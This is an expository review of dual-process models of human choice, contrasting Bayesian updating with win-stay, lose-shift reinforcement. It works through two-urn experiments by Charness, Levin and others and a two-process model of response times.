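# Bayesian updating and reinforcement learning as two processes in human decisions

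## Intuitive and deliberate decision processes

People often choose between options with unknown payoffs, guided by little except the results of earlier choices. Psychologists and economists have built a family of models in which two processes compete to produce each decision. The deliberative process is slow and controlled. It updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, and then picks the option with the best expected payoff, with some noise. The reinforcement process is fast and intuitive. It favours actions that paid off before and avoids those that did not. The two processes often favour the same option, but a gambler can easily face a choice where they favour different ones.

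Suppose a casino has two slot machines, A and B. On good nights, A pays out on 60% of plays and B on 80%. On bad nights, A pays out on 20% of plays and B never does. Good and bad nights are equally common. The gambler knows all of this, but not which kind of night it is. At first the machines are equally good, since each pays out on 40% of plays on average. The gambler plays A and wins. A win on A is three times as likely on a good night as on a bad one, so the gambler should now switch to B, which is better on good nights. The natural response, however, is to play A again.

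Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. The probability of a good night before any play, 0.5, is the prior. The probability after the win is the posterior belief:

P(good | win) = P(win | good) × P(good) / P(win) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

With that belief, A has a 50% chance of paying on the next play (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) and B has a 60% chance (0.75 × 0.8). A loss on A lowers the probability of a good night to one third, which leaves A with a 33% chance and B with 27%, so after a loss the gambler should stay with A.

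Reinforcement has a longer history in psychology. Early in the twentieth century Edward Thorndike, who timed cats as they learned to escape from puzzle boxes, proposed the law of effect, under which animals tend to repeat responses that bring satisfaction and drop those that bring discomfort. The simplest version for choices is win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating a choice after a win and changing it after a loss. A person can follow this rule without any beliefs about what makes a win likely. Zeppelin University's *Economic Rationality and Competing Behavioral Rules*, the outline of a research project under the economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer, calls such processes "belief-free" and groups them with imitation, the copying of actions that succeeded for other people. Reinforcement and imitation both differ from inertia, the tendency to repeat the previous choice whatever its outcome.

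If the gambler starts on machine A, win-stay, lose-shift gives the wrong choice after either a win or a loss. Researchers call this conflict, because the two processes favour different options. If the gambler starts on B, win-stay, lose-shift agrees with the Bayesian calculation after every outcome, which is called alignment. B pays only on good nights, so a win there proves the night is good, and staying is right. A loss cuts the probability of a good night to one sixth, which makes A the better machine. In this literature, an error is a choice that departs from what Bayesian updating prescribes, whichever process produced it. Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer (2014), in *Fast or Rational?*, built their model of Bayesian and reinforcement processes around the contrast between conflict and alignment and tested it with balls drawn from two urns.

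### Automatic and controlled processing

The models draw on dual-process theory, the view that human thinking takes two forms, one intuitive and one reflective. The theory dates to the 1970s in research on reasoning. By 2004 the psychologist Keith Stanovich had listed 23 such theories, most with their own pair of labels, such as heuristic and analytic, associative and rule-based, or automatic and controlled. His own neutral labels, System 1 and System 2, became the popular ones. He later gave them up because they suggest that the brain has a single intuitive system when it has many.

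Dual-process theories described intuitive processing as fast, effortless, unconscious and prone to bias, and deliberate processing as slow, effortful, conscious and correct. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) reduced these lists to a few defining features. In their account, an intuitive process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, the limited capacity for holding and manipulating information in mind. A deliberate process needs working memory and lets a person reason about a supposition without mistaking it for a belief. They treat the other features, including speed, as typical correlates.

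The gambler's two processes fit this definition fairly well. The gambler has to imagine a good night and a bad night, keep them apart, and weigh them to work out that B is now better. Evans and Stanovich list conditioning and implicit learning as autonomous processes, and the pull back towards a machine that has just paid is closely related to both. Speed alone is a poor test, because a process is fast only relative to the other process on the same task. Ludwig, Ahrens and Achtziger (2020), in *Errors, fast and slow*, gave people probability problems that took more than 30 seconds on average, while decisions in the urn experiment took up to about three seconds.

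Researchers separate the processes by interfering with one of them, either by imposing a deadline or by having people memorise something while they reason. A standard case is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They also accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Later studies found that time pressure and memory load make people less logical and more swayed by belief. If the task had merely become harder, people should have guessed more, which would have weakened the influence of belief as well as logic.

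Differences between people support the same conclusion. Most participants in studies of probability judgment neglect base rates, the background frequencies that serve as priors in Bayes' rule, but a minority use them as the rule prescribes. On many such tasks, people who score higher on intelligence tests give the correct answer more often. This link largely disappears when familiar cues make the correct answer easy to find.

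Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to blame intuition for all mistakes. On machine B, for example, the unthinking gambler does as well as the statistician.

Automaticity comes in degrees. Researchers have found that a process can be obligatory, effortless or unconscious without being all three, though they once assumed that these properties always occurred together. Practice also makes a skill more automatic. When experimenters told golfers to attend to their swing, experienced golfers played worse and novices played better. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman placed intuitive judgment somewhere between perception, which is automatic, and deliberate reasoning. Evans and Stanovich accept a continuum within deliberation, since a person can reason carefully or casually, but they hold that the two types of process still differ in kind. The models of Bayesian and reinforcement choice require only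 that one process be more automatic than the other.

### Override or competition

Dual-process theorists disagree about how the two processes combine. Evans and Stanovich defend a default-interventionist design, in which an intuitive answer comes first and stands unless deliberation overrides it. On this view the gambler starts out inclined to play A again and calculates afterwards, if at all. Whether the gambler calculates depends partly on how right the first answer feels. People who feel confident spend less time rethinking, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy. In Steven Sloman's parallel-competitive design, both processes start together, each produces an answer, and the person resolves any conflict.

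De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, points out that both designs have trouble explaining how people know when to deliberate. In the usual default-interventionist account, deliberation monitors intuition and steps in when it detects a conflict. But to detect a conflict with the deliberate answer, the person must already have worked that answer out. The parallel design avoids this problem by keeping deliberation always on, which wastes effort whenever intuition would have been enough. The person must also either wait for the slow process, losing the speed of the fast one, or answer without knowing whether the slow process would have disagreed.

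In the Bayes-and-reinforcement models, the two processes compete. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2024) describe this competition in general terms in *Errors, Fast and Slow*. The two processes operate independently, without correcting each other or pooling their evidence. On each trial, one process is selected at random to determine the response. The process-selection probability, Δ, is the probability that this is the intuitive process. In Diederich and Trueblood's (2018) model, by contrast, intuition drives the early part of a single accumulation of evidence and deliberation drives the later part.

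Random selection avoids the waiting problem, because when reinforcement decides, the response need not wait for a calculation. However, the model represents selection only by a number, Δ, and doesn't explain how it happens. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani say only that selection is "possibly reflecting central executive processing", meaning the brain's general control functions. In an extended version, they let Δ be smaller on conflict trials, arguing that people who detect a conflict can inhibit the automatic response. That is psychologically plausible, but it brings back De Neys's puzzle, because something has to register the conflict before deliberation has finished.

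### Why response times help

Choices alone cannot show that two processes are at work, because one process with errors can produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 gamblers have just won on A, and 40 stay while 60 correctly switch. Perhaps all 100 did the calculation and 40 made a mistake. Or perhaps reinforcement decided a quarter of the choices and deliberation decided the rest, with gamblers staying 85% of the time under reinforcement and 25% under deliberation. That also gives 40 who stay (0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.40).

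The two stories differ in the response times they predict. In the second story, about 21 of the 40 errors come from the fast process, against only 4 of the 60 correct choices, so errors should be quicker on average. In the first story, there is no such reason to expect a gap. In the drift-diffusion model, the standard model of a single decision, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines both the choice and its response time. The simplest symmetric form of the model predicts identical times for errors and correct responses. More elaborate versions can fit fast or slow errors, so a gap suggests two processes but doesn't prove them. The comparison also has to be made within each person, because if quick people happen to be careless, errors will look fast in pooled data regardless of how each person decides.

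Psychologists have used response times in this way since the 1930s. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word. When the word BLUE appears in red ink, they still mostly answer "red", but more slowly than when the word is RED. The delay reveals a competing process that could not be detected from the correct answers alone.

### One kind of process or two

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, reject the division between intuitive and deliberate processes. They argue that both kinds of judgment follow rules of the form "if this cue, then that judgment", and often the same rule. For example, a ball player catches a high ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, without thinking about it, and sailors learn the same rule as an explicit test for whether another boat is on a collision course.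 Win-stay, lose-shift is also a rule of this form, and theorists have proposed Bayes' rule for both intuitive and deliberate judgments. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also note that if six either-or features are used to distinguish the two kinds of process, they make 64 combinations, of which a strict dual-process theory would allow only two.

Chun and Kruglanski (2006) found that people used base rates even under mental load, provided the information was short and simple. When people had to assemble the same information from several subsamples, they used it only if they had mental capacity to spare. So the effort seems to depend more on how the problem is presented than on the rule being applied.

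Evans and Stanovich reply that the 64-cell argument is aimed at a claim nobody made, since a dual-process theory needs only one feature that reliably separates the two types of processing. They add that two judgments can both follow rules and still come from different mechanisms. They concede that conflict between answers shows only that there are two sources of influence, so they rely on the findings about load, brain imaging and individual differences. A defender of the single system can answer that people under load switch to an easier rule. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible, partly because people can usually explain how they reached a correct answer but never cite belief bias as their reason for a wrong one.

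Kruglanski and Gigerenzer accept that rules can conflict and that some are easier to apply than others. In the gambler's case, they would deny only that the reinforcement rule must always be the quick one and the Bayesian rule the slow one. If they are right, a casino could make the Bayesian choice the easy one by posting tonight's updated odds above each machine, and the predictions about response times would weaken or even reverse.

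De Neys instead criticizes exclusivity, the assumption that intuition cannot produce certain answers, and he thinks it is just as much a problem for single-process theories that rely on it. Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which people answer a problem twice, first immediately, under a deadline and often a memory load, and then again with unlimited time. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. People who end up with 5 cents often gave that answer the first time. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extends the result to the Stroop task, where correct final answers were often correct from the start. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), restricting deliberation across a range of classic problems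 lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

In De Neys's model, intuition can supply both answers, with strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|, and deliberation starts when U passes a threshold. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 give an uncertainty of 0.5, so the stronger intuition may win without deliberation, while strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.9, so the person probably stops to think. De Neys suggests that correct intuitions come from practice, but admits that direct evidence for this is still thin. He also grants that no experiment can rule out exclusivity, the view that some answers come only from deliberation, because there is no agreed number of seconds after which deliberation begins. He cites a proposal by Oaksford and Hall (2016) that even Bayesian updating might be intuitive, with people combining a base rate and a description by unconsciously sampling from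 probability distributions.

A seasoned card player might therefore feel drawn to machine B as soon as A pays. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's model allows for a few such cases, since each process is noisy and sometimes picks the option the other would usually pick. But it would count them as errors of the reinforcement process, and if there were many, Bayesian updating could no longer be identified with the slow process.

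Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees with De Neys about exclusivity but thinks the problem starts earlier, with the experiments. A task that pits one process against another measures interference, and it supports few conclusions about how the disrupted process works by itself. Gamblers who stay on A after a win may update well when no recent win distracts them. Neutral trials, which leave out the cue for the intuitive process, are a partial remedy. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani found some in a reinforcement-learning experiment, on trials where the option a person had chosen last time was no longer available.

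## What Bayes' rule and reinforcement each recommend in a two-urn experiment

The example of the gambler's two slot machines is based on a laboratory experiment. In *When Optimal Choices Feel Wrong*, Charness and Levin (2005) had students draw balls from two urns whose contents depended on a hidden state of the world. They chose the contents so that Bayesian updating and reinforcement would sometimes favour different urns, and believed they were the first to study directly what people do in that situation.

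Charness and Levin illustrate the problem with a business example. An agency can send out a rookie salesperson at $15 an hour or a veteran at $30. The veteran is away in the first week, so the rookie goes and does surprisingly well. The agency's first thought is to send the rookie again, but the good week may also mean that business conditions are unusually favourable, in which case there is more to gain from sending the veteran. Charness and Levin suspect that the two approaches agree at least in part in most real settings, so they had to build a case where the approaches conflict.

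Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, later simplified the payments, and their version is the easiest to work through. Each urn holds six balls, and the two states, a and b, are equally likely.

| State | Left urn | Right urn |
|---|---|---|
| a (probability 1/2) | 4 black, 2 white | 6 black |
| b (probability 1/2) | 2 black, 4 white | 6 white |

The player knows all of this except which state applies. A black ball wins a fixed sum and a white ball wins nothing. The player draws a ball from either urn, looks at it, puts it back, and then draws again from either urn. The computer picks the state at random for each round, and it stays the same for both draws. Because the urns share a state, a ball from one is evidence about both. This differs from the standard gambling problem with two slot machines, where each machine has its own odds and a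 win on one is no evidence about the other.

### The best second draw

Suppose the first ball comes from the left urn and is black. Black is twice as likely in state a as in state b, so the posterior belief in state a rises from one half to two thirds:

P(a | black) = (1/2 × 4/6) / (1/2 × 4/6 + 1/2 × 2/6) = 2/3

A draw from the right urn wins in state a and loses otherwise, so it now wins with probability 2/3, or 6/9. A draw from the left urn can win in either state, with probability 2/3 × 4/6 + 1/3 × 2/6 = 5/9, so the player should switch to the right urn after this win.

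If the first ball from the left urn is white, the same calculation gives a probability of 1/3 for state a. Drawing next from the right urn then wins with probability 3/9, and drawing again from the left urn wins with probability 1/3 × 4/6 + 2/3 × 2/6 = 4/9, so the player should stay with the left urn after this loss.

If the player believes state a has probability p, the right urn wins with probability p and the left urn with probability (1 + p)/3, so the right urn is better whenever p is above one half. The player starts at one half, so any evidence for state a favours the right urn and any evidence for state b favours the left. A black ball from the left urn improves the chances of both urns, but it improves the right urn's chances three times as much. A player who thinks a black ball makes state a 51% likely will choose the same urn as one who thinks it makes state a 99% likely, so a correct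 choice shows only that the belief moved in the right direction.

Win-stay, lose-shift conflicts with Bayes' rule after every first draw from the left urn, since it means staying on the left after black and moving to the right after white. The two rules agree after a first draw from the right urn, because the ball's colour reveals the state. After a black ball the right urn is certain to win again, and after a white ball it cannot win.

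| First draw | Belief in a | Left wins next | Right wins next | Bayes' rule | Win-stay, lose-shift | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, black | 2/3 | 5/9 | 6/9 | switch | stay | conflict |
| Left, white | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/9 | stay | switch | conflict |
| Right, black | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | stay | stay | alignment |
| Right, white | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | switch | switch | alignment |

Because the prizes are equal, risk preferences cannot explain a wrong second draw. The better urn offers a higher chance of the same prize, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. *Fast or Rational?* uses this urn task and examines response times as well as errors.

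### The best first draw

The first draw wins half the time from either urn, so the choice of where to start depends on how useful that draw's information will be for the second. A player who starts on the right and then chooses the better urn for the second draw can expect 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 7/6 wins over the two draws. Starting on the left and then choosing the better urn gives 1/2 + 1/2 × 6/9 + 1/2 × 4/9 = 19/18, which is 1/9 of a win less.

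A player who starts on the left and follows win-stay, lose-shift can expect only 17/18 of a win. The same rule after a start on the right earns the maximum of 7/6, so by always starting on the right, a player who has never heard of Bayes' rule can do as well as one who applies it perfectly. A wrong second choice lowers expected wins by 1/9 after a left draw and by 1/3 after a right draw.

### Charness and Levin's three treatments

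Charness and Levin ran their experiment with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in sessions of about 45 minutes. A black ball paid $0.30 from the left urn and $0.35 from the right urn. This difference does not change any recommendation in the table above. Compared with equal pay, however, it doubles the cost of staying on the left after a black ball and halves the cost of switching to the right after a white ball.

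For the 59 students in the first treatment, the left urn held three balls of each colour in state b, so a ball drawn from it was a weak clue to the state. A black ball raised the probability of state a only to 4/7, and a white ball lowered it only to 2/5. Another 54 students had urns with the contents in the table above. Charness and Levin expected these students to make fewer errors, because the first ball was more informative and the calculations were simpler.

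The last 52 students took part in an information-only treatment. They used the strong-clue urns, but every first draw came from the left and paid nothing. They learned which colour would win only after they had seen the first ball, so that ball could not feel like a success or a failure. This works because the urns are symmetrical, so states a and b change places if white wins instead of black. These rounds are close to the neutral trials that Feiman recommends.

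In the weak-clue and strong-clue treatments, students played 60 rounds. For the first 20, the experimenters alternated the first urn between left and right, because a student who always started on the right would never face a conflict. After that, students chose where to start. The information-only treatment ran for 80 rounds to make up some of the lost earnings. In the last ten rounds of every treatment, the left urn became the higher-prize urn, and the main results exclude those rounds.

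### Error rates

The table shows how often students chose the wrong urn for their second draw.

| Treatment | After a right draw | After a left draw | Left draw, winning colour | Left draw, losing colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak clue | 4.0% | 47.5% | 58.1% | 34.0% |
| Strong clue | 5.0% | 48.3% | 41.2% | 54.4% |
| Information only | none made | 28.2% | 13.5% | 42.4% |

Errors were rare when Bayes' rule and reinforcement recommended the same choice, and 12% of the students made about three quarters of them. When the two disagreed and the first draw paid, students chose wrongly almost half the time. Of the 113 students in the two paid treatments, 111 had a higher error rate after draws from the left urn than after draws from the right urn.

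The students weren't guessing, even where their error rate was near 50%. Random choice would have given similar rates after black and white balls, but the actual rates differed by 13 to 24 points. Individual error rates after left draws also ranged from very low to very high. Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2016), in *Inertia and Decision Making*, found the same in a repetition with 44 students in Cologne and equal prizes. When Bayes' rule and reinforcement conflicted, mean error rates were 50% after a win and 56% after a loss, but few individuals were near 50%. One cluster of people erred less than a third of the time and another more than two thirds.

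Experience didn't help students in Charness and Levin's sessions either, as their error rates after left draws stayed flat or rose slightly from the early rounds to the late ones. They did better with their first draws. When they were free to choose where to start, they chose the right urn 72% of the time with the weak clue and 78% with the strong one.

### Complexity, cost and affect

The conflict decisions may be harder because a draw from the left urn requires Bayes' rule and then a weighted average, while a draw from the right urn requires no calculation. Charness and Levin tested this explanation with the strong clue. The overall error rate did not fall, but the pattern of errors changed. Students stayed on the left less often after a win and moved to the right more often after a loss, as if they had noticed that the left urn now held fewer black balls and trusted it less whatever the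 color of the first ball.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike the harder decision. In the last ten rounds of the weak-clue treatment, with the higher prize on the left, the best plan was to start on the left and stay there. That plan was worth 49/36 (about 1.36) times the smaller prize, compared with 31/24 (about 1.29) for starting on the right. Yet 54% of first draws came from the right urn. The 2003 working-paper version of *When Optimal Choices Feel Wrong* describes a tendency to make costly first choices that make the next one simpler, but concludes that complexity alone cannot explain the results.

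Cost is a rival explanation. In the main rounds, every error after a right draw cost at least a third of the 30-cent prize and every error after a left draw cost at most two ninths, so students may just have been careless when it was cheap. Charness and Levin estimated how each person's error rate depended on the expected cost of the error, measured in 30-cent prizes, and on three other factors:

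error rate = 0.317 − 1.49 × cost + 1.31 × cost² + 0.097 × left + 0.099 × affect + 0.081 × female

Here "left" equals 1 if the first draw came from the left urn, "affect" equals 1 if the first draw paid, and "female" equals 1 for women. Raising the cost of an error from zero to two ninths of a prize lowers the predicted error rate by about 27 percentage points. At the same cost, drawing first from the left urn raises it by about 10 points. That estimate depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve, because errors after left and right draws mostly have different costs.

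The effect of payment doesn't have this weakness, because the strong-clue and information-only treatments had the same urns and costs. When students had to draw first from the left urn and got a winning ball, 36.8% of their second draws were wrong in the strong-clue treatment, compared with 13.5% in the information-only treatment. After a losing ball, the rates were 56.4% and 42.4%. Charness and Levin conclude that much of the power of reinforcement comes from affect, the feeling that a success or failure produces, and that the pleasure of winning misleads people more than the disappointment of losing. They suggest that this pleasure might also keep successful investors putting money into their retirement accounts when standard theory implies they should spend more.

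But their design doesn't isolate emotion. They never measured it, and the information-only students practised the difficult decision about 70 times each, compared with about 16 times in the strong-clue treatment. Practice is an unlikely explanation, because error rates did not fall over time. It is harder to rule out that a win-or-loss signal triggers a habit without much feeling. *Part-Time Bayesians*, a later study of belief updating, describes reinforcement as a tendency that win-lose cues trigger. If so, removing the cue would lower the error rate whether or not the cue carries any emotion.

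Charness and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal prizes and then removed one difficulty at a time. With paid first draws, the error rate on second draws after a first draw from the left urn was 38.7%, about ten points lower than in the 2005 strong-clue treatment. They attribute the gap to the uneven prizes in the earlier task, which made it more complicated, so complexity seems to matter somewhat. Removing the payment and the win-or-loss signal cut errors after a winning colour from 37.5% to 18.8%. Errors after a losing colour stayed at 40%, which the experimenters could not explain.

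Next the experimenters dropped the first draw and told people that state a had a probability of 2/3, which did the Bayesian updating for them. The error rate rose to 30.2%. When the experimenters also did the remaining arithmetic, offering a die roll that won on five numbers out of nine for the left urn or six out of nine for the right, only 9 of 104 people chose the left.

So people had more trouble with the weighted average than with the updating. Charness and colleagues were not sure that the rise to 30.2% was real, but they suggested that, if it was, the cause might be representativeness, a bias that leads people to neglect base rates. Someone who takes a black ball as near proof of state a will pick the right urn, and telling that person that the true probability is only 2/3 removes this advantage. The same bias should have helped after a white ball too, which makes the 40% error rate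 there even more puzzling.

In *Red Chip, Blue Chip, One Chip, Two Chip*, Rodenburg also gave some participants the answer to the Bayesian calculation, in a different task. The participants, 180 commerce students, chose between two bets whose payoffs depended on which of two bags had been randomly selected. They then saw one poker chip from that bag and could change their bet. Students who received the Bayes' rule calculation did no better than the rest. Choices matched Bayes' rule more often when win-stay, lose-shift gave the same recommendation.

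Discussion reduced errors in the information-only rounds, where people working alone erred in 29.4% of second draws, pairs in 24.3% and groups of three in 9.2%. Charness and colleagues compared these figures with a simple model in which a share x of people always choose correctly and can persuade anyone they talk to, while everyone else errs with probability α. Individuals then err at the rate α(1 − x) and pairs at the rate α(1 − x)². Setting these equal to 0.294 and 0.243 gives x = 0.17 and α = 0.36, which implies that groups of three should err about 20% of the time. Their actual error rate was less than half that, so talking must have helped even groups in which nobody knew the answer at the start. Much of the error that remains without the win-or-loss signal therefore seems to come from misunderstanding, which people can clear up together.

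The effect of losing may be weaker because a white ball in all these experiments meant only the absence of a prize. The economist Matthew Ellman suggested to Charness and Levin that negative feelings might be stronger if people lost money. Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2017), in *Framing effects and the reinforcement heuristic*, found that describing outcomes as losses strengthened the impulse to leave an unsuccessful urn, but only when the person had freely chosen that urn.

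### Repeated choices and earlier rounds

Free choice also made a difference in the original experiment. Students who had chosen the left urn were about 20 to 25% more likely to draw from it again than students who had been told to start there. Charness and Levin call this a taste for consistency, and inertia would produce the same effect. It increased errors after a black ball, when the player should switch urns, and reduced them after a white ball, when the player should stay. Choosing to start on the left is already a mistake, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who makes that choice.

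The Cologne experiment makes that explanation less likely because it allows the same people to be compared across free and forced starts. Of the 44 students, 25 freely started on the left at least once. After a free start, they wrongly stayed following 74% of wins and wrongly left following 48% of losses. When the experimenters had dictated the left urn, the rates were 63% and 60%, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no reliable difference between those two. Inertia also affected the easy decisions. After a right draw, the error rate was 5.4% following a loss, when the correct choice was to switch urns, and 1.4% following a win, a gap that reinforcement alone would not produce.

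The clearest sign of reinforcement is a link between choices that Bayes' rule treats as unconnected. The computer drew a new state for every round, so the outcome of one round was useless for deciding where to start the next. Yet among the 56 students in Charness and Levin's paid treatments whose starts depended on whether their last left start had produced a black ball, 37 were more likely to start on the left again after black and 19 after white. Charness and Levin also report in the working paper that people who erred on their second draws were more likely to show this kind of dependence between rounds.

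## How two processes produce one choice and one response time

In the urn experiments, students made few mistakes when reinforcement and Bayes' rule favoured the same urn and many when they favoured different urns. *Fast or Rational?* accounts for this with a model in which either Bayesian updating or reinforcement determines each response. The model also makes predictions about response times. In a 2026 paper in *Cognitive Psychology*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani generalised it beyond urns and rewards to any task in which researchers can name an intuitive and a deliberative process and know beforehand which answer each one favours.

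### One process per response

The model has five quantities. The intuitive process determines the response with probability Δ, and the deliberative process determines it otherwise. Each process has a favoured option, the one it picks most often. The deliberative process picks its favoured option with probability P_D, and the intuitive process does so with probability P_I. Both probabilities lie between one half and one, so each process sometimes picks the other option. The mean response time is R_D for the deliberative process and R_I for the intuitive process. In the basic model, a process takes the same time on average whichever option it picks.

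The option that deliberation favours counts as the correct answer. In tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between two snacks, "correct" means only the option that deliberation picks most often. The probability of a correct answer is then a weighted average:

In conflict: P(correct) = (1 − Δ) × P_D + Δ × (1 − P_I)

In alignment: P(correct) = (1 − Δ) × P_D + Δ × P_I

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assume that the intuitive process is faster on average (R_I < R_D) and more consistent (P_I > P_D), meaning that it picks its favoured option more often than deliberation picks its own. They argue that it is more consistent because an automatic process works much like a fixed link between a stimulus and a response, which leaves less room for variation than a calculation does. A consistent process can still be inaccurate. For example, a gambler who always returns to the machine that has just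 paid is consistent, but makes the wrong choice whenever that machine is A.

Suppose that deliberation and the intuitive process each determine half of the responses (Δ = 0.5). Deliberation chooses the correct option with probability P_D = 0.7 and takes R_D = 2.0 seconds on average. The intuitive process chooses the option it favours with probability P_I = 0.9 and takes R_I = 0.8 seconds on average. In 100 conflict trials, deliberation produces 35 correct answers and 15 errors. The intuitive process favours the wrong option, so it produces 5 correct answers and 45 errors. The 40 correct answers take (35 × 2.0 + 5 × 0.8) / 40 = 1.85 seconds on average, and the 60 errors take (15 × 2.0 + 45 × 0.8) / 60 = 1.10 seconds. In 100 alignment trials, the intuitive process favours the correct option, so it produces 45 correct answers and 5 errors.

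| Response | From deliberation | From intuition | Total | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, correct | 35 | 5 | 40 | 1.85 s |
| Conflict, error | 15 | 45 | 60 | 1.10 s |
| Alignment, correct | 35 | 45 | 80 | 1.325 s |
| Alignment, error | 15 | 5 | 20 | 1.70 s |

In this version of the model, the average response time over all 100 trials is 1.4 seconds in both conflict and alignment. Correct answers are slower in conflict only because the fast process rarely produces them. *Fast or Rational?* more broadly predicts longer response times in conflict, but a delay across all answers would require an extra step in the model, such as time to notice the conflict.

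### Which assumption each prediction needs

The four predictions follow from a single formula. If a share s of some kind of answer comes from deliberation, the mean time for that kind of answer is

R_I + s × (R_D − R_I)

Because deliberation is slower, answers take longer the more of them come from deliberation. Bayes' rule gives the odds that deliberation, and not intuition, produced a given answer. They equal (1 − Δ)/Δ multiplied by the ratio of the two processes' probabilities of giving that answer. Since the first factor is the same everywhere, only the ratios matter:

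- correct answers in conflict: P_D / (1 − P_I), which is 7 in the example
- errors in conflict: (1 − P_D) / P_I, which is 1/3
- correct answers in alignment: P_D / P_I, which is 7/9
- errors in alignment: (1 − P_D) / (1 − P_I), which is 3

| Prediction | Condition on the probabilities | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers are slower in conflict than in alignment | P_I > 1/2 | Intuition is faster |
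| Errors are commoner in conflict than in alignment | P_I > 1/2 | Neither |
| Errors are faster than correct answers in conflict | P_D + P_I > 1 | Intuition is faster |
| Errors are slower than correct answers in alignment | P_I > P_D | Intuition is faster and more consistent |

The conditions in the first three rows always hold, because each process picks its favoured option more than half the time. The condition in the last row can fail. If P_I drops from 0.9 to 0.6 in the example, correct answers in alignment take 1.45 seconds and errors take 1.31 seconds. Intuition now makes mistakes more often than deliberation does, so a mistake is more likely to be fast.

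Comparing conflict with alignment also assumes that deliberation is equally fast and accurate in both. This is doubtful in the urn task, because the second draw takes more calculation after the left urn than after the right one. If the left urn is harder, a single process would make more errors there and take longer to answer correctly. Comparing errors with correct answers within one kind of trial avoids this problem, so the speed of errors is better evidence for two processes than the error rate or the Stroop-like delay.

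The difference in error rates between conflict and alignment is Δ × (2P_I − 1), which is 0.40 in the example. Since 2P_I − 1 is less than one, Δ is larger than this difference. In Charness and Levin's strong-clue treatment, the difference was about 43 percentage points, so reinforcement would have determined at least 43% of second draws if deliberation had been equally reliable after both urns. Deliberation probably wasn't equally reliable, so 43% is probably too high for a lower bound.

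Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025), in *Noise and Bias*, avoid this problem by assuming that deliberation becomes more reliable as the difference in value between the options grows. When the options are almost equally good, deliberation is close to chance whether or not the heuristic agrees with it, so any jump in the error rate at that point must come from the heuristic. In choices between lotteries, where the heuristic was to take a sure payment whenever one was available, the jump was about 56 percentage points.

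On neutral trials, which involve only deliberation, people in the example would answer 70% correctly, between the 40% for conflict and the 80% for alignment. Accuracy is again lower than under alignment only if intuition is more consistent than deliberation. In the basic model, neutral answers are also the slowest, at 2.0 seconds, because none of them comes from the fast process. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani do not treat this as a real prediction, since people may need extra time to deal with a conflict.

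None of the predictions depends on exact values for the five quantities. Researchers therefore cannot compare the model with others on how closely it fits a set of data, but an experiment can contradict it. Such a result would count against the joint hypothesis that two processes produce the choices and that the researcher has identified them correctly.

### Time to notice a conflict

Psychologists usually explain the Stroop delay differently, as the time the brain takes to detect that two responses are competing and hold back the automatic one. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani model this by adding a delay to every response, t_C in conflict and t_A in alignment, with t_C at least as long as t_A. They also let the process-selection probability differ, with Δ_C for conflict no larger than Δ_A for alignment.

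All four predictions still hold. Suppose that noticing a conflict takes 0.2 seconds and lowers the probability of an intuitive response from 0.5 to 0.3. In conflict, people now answer 52% of trials correctly, taking 2.13 seconds when correct and 1.53 seconds when wrong. Results in alignment stay the same. Errors in conflict were faster than correct answers in alignment (1.10 against 1.325 seconds) but are now slower, so Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani leave that comparison out of their predictions.

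If the two processes are equally fast, the extra delay alone makes correct answers slower when the processes conflict. A Stroop-like delay therefore doesn't show that the processes differ in speed. But if their speeds are equal, errors and correct answers would take equally long within each kind of trial.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani write that, in this case, errors would still be more common in conflict even if intuition were the less consistent process. But their proof assumes that intuition is the more consistent one, and the result can fail without that assumption. For example, if P_D = 0.9, P_I = 0.6, Δ_A = 0.8 and Δ_C = 0.1, people get 66% of alignment trials right and 85% of conflict trials, because conflict leads them to rely more on deliberation, the more consistent process here. They also write that, with more than two options, the consistency assumption is needed to show that correct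 answers are slower in conflict, but their proof does not use it.

### More than two options

With more than two options, a process's favoured option is the one it picks most often, even if it picks that option less than half the time. Most of the reasoning for two options still applies, but a person can now make two kinds of error on a conflict trial, giving either the answer that intuition favours or one that neither process favours. The model predicts fast errors only for the intuitive answer.

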